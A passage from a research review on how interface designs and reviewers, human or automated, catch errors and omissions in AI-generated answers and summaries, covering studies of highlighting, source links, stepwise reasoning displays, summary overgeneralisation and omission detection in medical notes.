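In a follow-up, the same people worked through 20 more answers, and the researchers reversed the detector's labels on ten of them. Participants answered 78.6% of the quiz questions correctly on those ten and 90.0% on the others, even though the researchers had warned them that highlights could be wrong. The 78.6% is almost the same as the score without highlights in the main experiment, but this is only weak evidence that wrong highlights do no harm, because the follow-up used different answers and came last, when people had more practice and may have been tired. The follow-up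 also doesn't separate the effect of missed errors from that of false alarms, since reversing labels can create both.

### Hiding doubtful text

An interface could also remove doubtful text. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) tested this with 148 employees of one company, who read ChatGPT's biographies of obscure people. On average, 43% of the facts in a biography were false. Each participant saw one of five versions of the text. After each biography, they judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and could open the Wikipedia article to check.

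| Version | Statements judged correctly | Reported trust, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 78% | 3.22 |
| False parts highlighted | 66% | 3.23 |
| True parts highlighted | 78% | 3.31 |
| False parts removed | 86% | 3.87 |
| False parts made vague | 90% | 3.87 |

The vague version might replace "before moving to Paris in 1950" with "before moving to another country in the 1950s". People who saw either version without false claims judged statements significantly more accurately than people who saw the false parts highlighted. Neither version was significantly better than the original text.

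Highlighting the false parts didn't help here, unlike in the experiments with cars and company documents, possibly because people with these highlights opened Wikipedia less often (in 37% of tasks, compared with 58% for the original text). That difference isn't statistically significant either, but it would make sense if some readers relied on the highlighting instead of checking.

Hiding text also changes the task, because a participant could reject a false statement simply because it was missing from the biography, without noticing any error. The researchers also used human labels to decide what to hide, so the system made far fewer mistakes than an automatic detector might. An automatic detector would remove some true facts and leave some false ones, and the higher trust would give readers less reason to look for the false ones. Hiding doubtful claims may suit someone who just wants a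 usable answer, but a reviewer needs to see the original to catch the detector's mistakes.

### Links to sources

A source link can turn a judgment about plausibility into a comparison with evidence, provided that the reader opens it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. With only two possible answers, anyone who disagreed with a wrong one was right, so the results give detection and false-alarm rates:

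| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% |

These detection rates are very low because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study. Without sources, participants rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. Sources reversed this, and people caught the most errors when they saw links without an explanation. Explanations made them more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong.

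Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, while 45 clicked at least once in every task that had links. When the chatbot's answer was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but didn't open them. Those who opened a source also spent about twice as long on each question. Careful people may click more, so the links may not account for the whole difference in accuracy.

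People who opened a source still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the sources were mostly accurate and relevant. The links led to whole web pages, so readers had to find the right line themselves. Kim and colleagues didn't test links to exact passages, like those in the assistant for court files, but the time they save is a good reason to prefer them.

### Contradictions within and between answers

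Three of Kim and colleagues' 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but gave figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Participants rejected 30.3% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 16.7% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions occurred by chance in three questions, which may also have been easier. Even with a contradictory explanation, participants accepted the wrong answer about 70% of the time. An interface could point out the contradiction instead of relying on the reader to notice it.

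Comparing several answers can reveal contradictions between them. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, a participant noticed that ChatGPT had dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and later to 2006, asked more questions, and eventually reached the right answer. But comparing answers won't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, as with Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes.

Showing people alternative answers raised their accuracy in Xu and colleagues' study, but in Shi and colleagues' study, people who saw alternatives corrected the AI less often. People shown a list of answers may pick one even when all are wrong. Marking only where the answers disagree might avoid this, but neither study tested that design.

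### Breaking reasoning into steps

Models often present their reasoning as a long block of text, where one wrong number is easy to miss. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) recruited 129 students at two American universities to review solutions to school mathematics problems, and analysed results from 125. Each student had unlimited time to review ten solutions, nine of which contained a planted error.

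Each student used one of four formats. The plain format showed the reasoning as ordinary text. The interactive text revealed one step at a time. The interactive program showed the steps as lines of simple code that the student could run through. The interactive graph showed quantities as boxes and connected them with lines representing the operations. All three interactive formats kept the problem and a summary of its numbers beside the solution, and gave each quantity its own colour.

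| Format | Correct verdicts, all ten solutions | Errors detected (possible range) | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 71–82% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 78–90% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Interactive program | 82.5% | 81–92% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 84–95% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

Zhou and colleagues call the percentages of correct verdicts error detection rates, but they include the one sound solution. Someone who called every solution wrong would score 90%, higher than any of the groups. The ranges in the table come from the fact that, if a student detects a share *d* of the errors and accepts sound solutions with probability *c*,

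$$\text{correct verdicts} = 0.9d + 0.1c$$

Since *c* must lie between 0 and 1, the detection rate was between 71% and 82% with plain text and between 84% and 95% with the graph. These ranges don't overlap, so students with the graph detected more errors regardless of how they judged the sound solutions. However, each student saw only one sound solution, so the experiment can't measure false alarms well.

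Identifying the faulty step is better evidence than the verdict, because a student can't do it by calling every solution wrong. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a random guess would be right at most a quarter of the time. Students did significantly better on both verdicts and faulty steps with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text, but the three didn't differ significantly from one another. None of them differed significantly from plain text in time. The paper reports the same test statistic for verdicts, faulty steps and time, which is almost certainly a mistake for at least two of them.

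The problems were easy for these students, which limits how far the results apply to harder material. One problem asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. An undergraduate can work out that this is 5 feet by 10 feet, or 50 square feet, and then look for the step that went wrong. The interactive formats evidently helped people notice mistakes in arguments they understood. They may not help someone who can't tell whether a step in a graduate physics problem is valid, and a tidy graph might make a bad argument more convincing.

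In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) showed 192 people GPT-4o mini's answers to medical questions, half of which were wrong. One group saw each answer as a diagram of supporting and opposing arguments, with an uncertainty score for each argument. Other groups saw uncertainty highlighted word by word, one score for the whole answer, or no uncertainty at all. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. People with the diagram checked outside sources less, and those with highlighted words agreed with the AI more.

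The diagram resembles Zhou and colleagues' graph, but the tasks differ. Readers can check a school mathematics problem using only what is on the screen, but they have to look up a claim about a disease, because it can fit the argument and still be false. A display that keeps them studying the argument may distract them from looking up the claim.

Colour coding carries a similar risk. Zhou and colleagues based theirs partly on *HoT* (2025), which gives matching highlights to facts in a question and the parts of the answer that use them. *HoT* warns that such highlights might persuade people to accept wrong answers, so it used another model to rate each highlight so that doubtful ones could be faded. The model gave low ratings to 13.8% of the highlights in wrong answers and 6.0% of those in right answers. But it gave high ratings to 73.0% of the highlights in wrong answers, so most would still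 look trustworthy.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's view

An interface can also delay the AI's output rather than change how it looks. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is usually cited as the origin of this approach in AI-assisted decisions. It tested *cognitive forcing functions*, which are features that make people think before they accept advice, for example by asking for their own decision first. These reduced over-reliance significantly compared with showing the AI's recommendation alongside an explanation. They mostly helped people who enjoy demanding thinking.

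A person who reaches their own verdict before seeing the AI's can compare the two, instead of only asking whether the AI's sounds reasonable. That may be why teachers in the EduPanel study rarely adopted the planted errors, though the study didn't test this explanation.

A reviewer can read a chatbot's answer and mark suspected errors before seeing an automated critic's comments. This takes little extra time if they were going to read the answer anyway, whereas writing a full answer of their own first would defeat much of the purpose of using a chatbot. The interface would also record which errors the reviewer had found alone, so an organisation could see when the critic's comments had led a reviewer to drop a correct objection.

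### Trust and preference

Much research on these displays measures only what people report. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) found that all six ways of showing factuality scores raised people's trust in the model. People who at first thought the answer inaccurate came to trust the model more, while those who thought it accurate came to trust it less. The scores may have corrected people's first impressions, but extreme ratings also tend to move towards the middle when people rate something twice.

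*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) found that people preferred and trusted a design that coloured every phrase by its factuality score, and felt that it made answers easier to check. People who feel that checking is easier may not catch more errors, however. *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of answers based on retrieved documents, found that people's trust didn't always match the answers' objective quality. Some participants ignored the explanations when they felt they knew the topic.

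Trust can also rise along with accuracy without being a good measure of it. When the AI was wrong in Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. People also detected more of the errors, but about two thirds of them were still mistaken.

### Design rules with support from several experiments

Reviewers should be able to reach the evidence quickly. In Kim and colleagues' study, links helped people reject wrong answers, and quotations seemed to help DeepMind's less practised fact-checkers. The results from the court files also suggest that quick access to evidence helps.

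AI explanations need more caution. They lowered error detection in Kim and colleagues' experiment and brought no measurable gain over coloured highlights in the one by Kamei and colleagues. In DeepMind's study, showing explanations together with the AI's verdict led to over-reliance. Zhou and colleagues' formats are an exception, which makes sense because the students could check every step themselves. So it is reasonable to show detailed reasoning when reviewers can verify it on the screen, and to put sources first when they can't.

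The experiments with cars, company documents and U-Lens suggest that highlighting specific passages saves effort and can improve accuracy. But highlighting also makes reviewers depend on the detector. Before adopting it, a team should measure how many natural errors its detector misses and how many of the missed errors its reviewers still catch.

That test has to count the errors reviewers find, because their satisfaction is a poor substitute. Kamei and colleagues' participants favoured explanations that hadn't improved their scores, and Buçinca and colleagues found a trade-off between how much people liked and trusted a system and how well they performed with it. A team that lets reviewers choose the screen they like may well end up rejecting one that makes them think more carefully.

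## Do readers notice what AI summaries get wrong or leave out?

People use AI summaries in two ways that call for different kinds of checking. Sometimes the summary itself is under review, as when a model drafts a doctor's note from a recorded consultation and the doctor has to make sure the note is right. In other cases, people read the summary instead of a long text they should have reviewed, such as a report, a very long answer or the log of an AI agent's work. They are then looking for errors in the long text but see only what the summary mentions.

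In the second case, the reader's detection rate is the share of errors that the summary mentions, multiplied by the share of those that the reader recognises. Suppose a summary mentions 60% of the errors in an agent's log and the reader recognises 80% of them, so the reader catches 48% of all the errors. A tired reviewer reading the full log might catch only a third, while a careful one might catch 70%. The reader can't catch more than 60% without opening the log, however closely they study the summary.

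Omissions are also harder to catch than false statements when someone reviews the summary itself. Suppose page 19 of a 30-page medical record mentions that the patient takes a blood thinner. If the summary says the patient takes no blood thinners, a reviewer can search the record for them and find the mistake. If the summary doesn't mention blood thinners, every sentence in it may be true. The reviewer then has to think of blood thinners unprompted or read the whole record, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

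### How AI summaries distort their sources

Many errors in summaries come from leaving out the limits on a true finding. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles. It looked for three kinds of broadening: a result about particular patients becomes a claim about a whole group, a past-tense finding is restated in the present tense, or a finding becomes a recommendation. One article concluded that two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group.

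Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The summaries by newer models contained many more:

| Model | Broad conclusions, ordinary request | Broad conclusions, told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
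| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse, and across the study it roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee can only guess why. They single out Claude as the exception because its summaries didn't differ significantly from the abstracts. That is convincing for Claude 3.5 but less so for Claude 3.7, which produced only one fewer broad summary than ChatGPT-4.5, whose difference from the abstracts was statistically significant.

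Peters and Chin-Yee also had three of the models summarise 100 full medical articles that experts had summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of containing a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'. The difference in how often such conclusions appeared is smaller than the difference in odds. If 30% of the experts' summaries contained one, about 68% of the models' would, a little over twice as many.

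Some of these changes wouldn't mislead readers. For example, the study counts it as broadening when an abstract reports that coffee "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats and the summary states that coffee doesn't increase them. Peters and Chin-Yee compared the summaries with the original wording and didn't judge whether the broader claims were justified. So the percentages show that the models tend to broaden claims, but they overstate how often readers would be misled.

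Newer systems still have the problem when they combine many sources. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested seven systems that search for documents and write reports with citations. For each main conclusion in a report, one AI agent collected supporting evidence from the cited documents, and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted the conclusion. An AI judge then scored how far the conclusion went beyond the evidence. These are the results on the largest of four sets of questions:

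| System | Conclusions materially overstated | Of which severely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 27% | 2% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

In one case, a report concluded that one way of generating images looked more promising than another. In a paper it cited, human judges preferred the first method, but that method lost on a standard benchmark. A reader who checked the citation might reasonably stop after finding the supporting result. Since an AI produced the scores, they are better evidence of how the systems compare than of the exact number of misleading conclusions. Anthropic's models did worse here than OpenAI's, the reverse of the order in the earlier study, so a reader can't assume that one company's models will be faithful on every kind of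 task.

AI summaries may overstate findings partly because models read too little of their sources. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) tested one model, which in some fields rated a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion section. A summary that is faithful to the abstract could therefore still overstate the paper's result.

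Medical summaries have been studied more closely for missing information. *OmitEHR* (2026) cites work by Kahl and colleagues in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions but only five hallucinations (statements the chart didn't support) in 147 AI summaries of patients' charts. The gap was smaller in Williams and colleagues' study of GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits, where 47% contained an omission and 42% a hallucination. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, tested seven AI scribes, products that listen to a consultation and draft the note, and found that omissions were the most common error.

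A single hallucination may be more dangerous than a single omission. In *For the record*, a review of such products, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) report that 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes contained hallucinations and that the notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Of the hallucinations, 44% could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. Serious hallucinations therefore affected about 0.6% of note sentences, and serious omissions about 0.6% of transcript sentences. Because a transcript usually has many more sentences than the note, serious omissions probably outnumber serious hallucinations.

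### How many of these errors do readers notice?

*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) gave reviewers nearly ideal conditions. Seven British family doctors invented 70 patient records, each covering ten consultations. GPT-4 and one of the doctors each summarised every record in about 100 words. Three other doctors then rated both summaries. They had the full record available but were not told who had written which summary.

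The doctors gave the human summaries an average of 7.39 out of 10 and GPT-4's 7.00. They considered GPT-4's less likely to omit something important but far more likely to contain unnecessary detail. They reported 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the human ones. In one summary, GPT-4 wrote that a doctor increased a diabetes drug because the patient's condition was getting worse. The record showed that the patient had simply tolerated the starting dose, and the blood test that would have shown any worsening hadn't been done yet. The reviewer found the error by going back to the record.

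These results are better evidence about the summaries than about the reviewers, because nobody had planted errors or established how many there were. The 11 reported inaccuracies could be nearly all of the errors or only a small share. The doctors also guessed correctly about 90% of the time whether a person or GPT-4 had written a summary, so their opinions of AI could have affected their ratings. The conditions were more generous than in normal practice. Reading a record before summarising it took a median of about seven minutes, which is most of a standard ten-minute appointment in Britain, and a doctor who did that for every patient would have little need for a summary.

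Few studies report how often people notice omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects several detection rates from other research. In a study by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions, a figure the 2026 paper treats as optimistic. Twelve radiologists caught an average of 61.8% of missing words in reports, with a range of 42% to 92%. A missing word is easier to catch than a missing fact because the sentence around it may no longer make sense.

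A third result goes against the idea that omissions are harder to notice than factual errors. In a study by Biro and colleagues, physicians caught between a quarter and a third of each. This appears to be the study that used AI-drafted patient messages. Those messages contained only four errors in total, so a comparison of the two kinds depends heavily on which examples the researchers chose.

Specialists can sometimes notice an omission without going back to the source, because they know what ought to be there. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten specialists each wrote a short summary of the research on one question. They then reviewed summaries on other questions, without knowing which were by colleagues and which by three older AI models, and took off a point for each flaw. For incompleteness,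 they deducted an average of 1.14 points from their colleagues' summaries and 1.60 from those by Anthropic's Sonnet, a difference that could be due to chance. They complained about missing concepts and references, and they valued details such as doses. These reviewers averaged about 22 years of medical experience, and a patient reading the same summary would have been much less likely to notice that a dose was missing.

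Other studies measure whether readers trust a summary, which is easier to ask about than whether they notice errors or omissions. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 69 people with a background in machine learning rated abstracts of research papers. Each abstract had three versions: the original, one that Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model wrote from the full paper, and the original as edited by the same model. The researchers told participants who had written each version in half of the conditions and asked them to guess in the other half.

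Participants couldn't reliably tell which abstracts involved AI, although they were confident that they could. They rated the edited versions highest and the fully AI-written ones lowest. Their beliefs about who wrote an abstract also affected how clear and credible they found it. But they rated qualities such as trustworthiness and logical structure, and didn't have to find claims that the paper didn't support, so an edited abstract that read better but exaggerated the result could have scored very well.

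The order in which people read summaries and reviews matters too. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 Americans four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash. Some participants rated each product after reading its description, again after an AI summary of customer reviews, and again after four actual reviews. Others read the reviews before the summary. The researchers had rewritten Amazon's own AI summaries to be favourable or unfavourable, for example by changing fast autofocus to slow autofocus. In half of the cases, the summary was favourable and the reviews were unfavourable, or the reverse.

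Judging by the published regression, the AI summary moved people's opinion of a product by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they read it before the reviews, but by only about 0.4 when they read it after. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. When the summary and reviews conflicted, people sided more with the reviews. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that reading the source can undo a misleading first impression. But participants were required to read the reviews, and there were only four. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that people who see an AI summary in search results are less likely to click on any links.

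Participants also underestimated the summary's effect on them. In about 28% of cases, the summary changed a participant's opinion more than the reviews did, but the participant ranked the reviews as more helpful. Wang and colleagues measured influence but did not ask whether the summary matched the reviews. A participant might have noticed the conflict and still thought the summary reflected hundreds of other customers.

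### Why review worked for dictated notes

The best-known evidence that review works comes from medical notes that doctors dictated. O'Kane and colleagues write that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures are the percentages of notes that contained such errors, and they come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018). The researchers listened to recordings of 217 notes that doctors at two American health systems had dictated in 2016, and compared them with each version of the text. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly affect the patient's future care, including indirectly through a billing mistake.

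| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in all 217 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition output | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After a professional transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed it | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists, who normally correct the text while listening to the recording, removed about 91% of the significant errors. The doctors then removed about half of the rest. Doctors who sign AI-drafted notes rarely have a transcriptionist to correct them first, so the doctors' figure is the better guide to what their review achieves. It is still a rough guide, because a professional had already missed the errors that reached them.

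Speech recognition errors are also easier to see than errors in AI summaries, which tend to be fluent even when they're wrong. In one note, speech recognition turned "follow up in 3 to 5 days" into "neck veins are evaluated", an error a reader may spot without the recording.

The study shows that people can catch omissions about as well as insertions when they check the text against the source line by line. Between the first version and the signed one, errors in which words were missing fell by 95%, and errors in which words were added fell by 96%. Reviewers can check a transcript by listening to each word and looking for it on the page, because a transcript should contain everything. A summary is supposed to leave most things out, so the reviewer also has to decide whether each missing item matters.

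Reviewers missed some omissions even here. One doctor prescribed the opioid oxycodone every four hours "PRN", meaning only when needed. The software dropped that abbreviation, and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back. The remaining instruction, to take the drug every four hours for pain, still made sense without it.

### Can automated checks find what is missing?

An AI judge can compare a summary with its source much faster than a person can, but it also has difficulty finding omissions. *One note in three* (2026), a study of three AI scribes in actual use, reports that models given the transcript scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at telling notes with added or altered content from clean ones, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when content was missing. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure. Omissions are harder to detect because the judge can check each statement in the note against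 the transcript but has no list of missing facts to check.

Rewording the judge's instructions didn't help within the usual limits on how long it could reason. With more room to reason and a prompt that another program had optimised, the judge flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of notes without one. It did better on omissions rated critical, catching 58.9% of them. Suppose 200 of 1,000 notes are missing something important. At the overall rates, the judge would flag 74 of them, miss 126, and raise about 50 false alarms. It would be a reasonable way to choose which notes to reread first, but the absence of a flag would be little evidence that a note was complete.

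The judge's 36.9% is lower than the 50.4% that Bedi and colleagues found for clinicians with the source beside them, but this doesn't establish that clinicians are better. The judge's score is a share of notes, while the clinicians' is a share of omissions, and they checked different texts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* also had no human reviewers of its own to compare with the judge.

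*Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which both people and an AI assessed summaries from the same app. The app, made by the researchers' own company, uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet to summarise the symptoms, medication and other data that patients enter. Nineteen participants, including specialist nurses and doctors, compared summaries with the patients' data, and a model from the French company Mistral scored 103 summaries. The two used different scoring criteria, so their scores can't be compared directly. The AI judge gave low scores for completeness mainly because summaries didn't repeat the patient's name after the first sentence. The clinicians objected to problems with medication doses, and it turned out that the app hadn't given Claude the medication data they expected. An AI judge that compares a summary only with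 the data the model received can't detect that data was missing.

Better tools start from the source instead of the summary. *OmitEHR* first ranks the sentences in a patient's record by importance, which it infers from what clinicians included in years of their own summaries. A model then checks the AI summary against the highest-ranked sentences, and the tool lists any that the summary doesn't cover. In a blinded review of 25 hospital stays, clinicians confirmed an average of 5.64 omissions per summary from this list, compared with 3.32 when a language model looked for omissions on its own.

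In Kahl and colleagues' study, clinicians flagged only 0.31 omissions per summary, about one eighteenth as many as *OmitEHR* counted. The two studies used different summaries, and *OmitEHR* applied a lenient standard, counting an omission if at least one clinician agreed with it. Even so, a gap that large makes it plausible that clinicians recognise many omissions when they see them listed but would not notice them on their own.

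*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) tests for omissions by changing a fact in the source and calculating how likely a language model would then be to write the same summary. For example, if a record mentions the drug warfarin, the method replaces it with another drug. The probability should drop sharply if the summary mentions warfarin and change little if it doesn't. The best version scored 0.825 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5, compared with 0.640 for the best method that only compared the texts. But it became much less accurate when the researchers reworded the source without changing its meaning. Someone also has to choose which facts to test, which is a large part of the work of finding omissions.

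AI critics may also miss overgeneralised claims because they tend to rate them highly. *Generics in science communication* found that language models rated broad, unqualified scientific statements more highly than laypeople or experts did. A critic with that tendency might not flag a summary that turns "patients in this trial improved" into "the treatment works". Asking it to list every limit on dose, duration and population in the source that the summary omits would probably work better than asking whether the summary is accurate.

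An AI critique therefore probably reduces the number of omissions that readers miss, if the critic has the full source. The evidence is indirect, because the test of *OmitEHR* didn't compare clinicians reviewing summaries with and without its list. Saunders and colleagues made that kind of comparison in 2022 and found that critiques helped raters find more planted flaws in summaries, but they didn't count omissions separately. A critic that reads only the summary can point out that something, such as a dose, seems to be missing, but it can't detect the omission of a blood thinner mentioned only on page 19 of the source.

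The case for a second AI summary is weaker, because two copies of the same model will often agree on what is unimportant. Different products vary more, perhaps too much for a comparison to be useful. O'Kane and colleagues report that when several AI scribes processed the same consultation, only 35.8% of their statements were consistent. A reader who compared two such notes would have many differences to check, most of them probably harmless, and the comparison would not reveal anything that both notes had left out.
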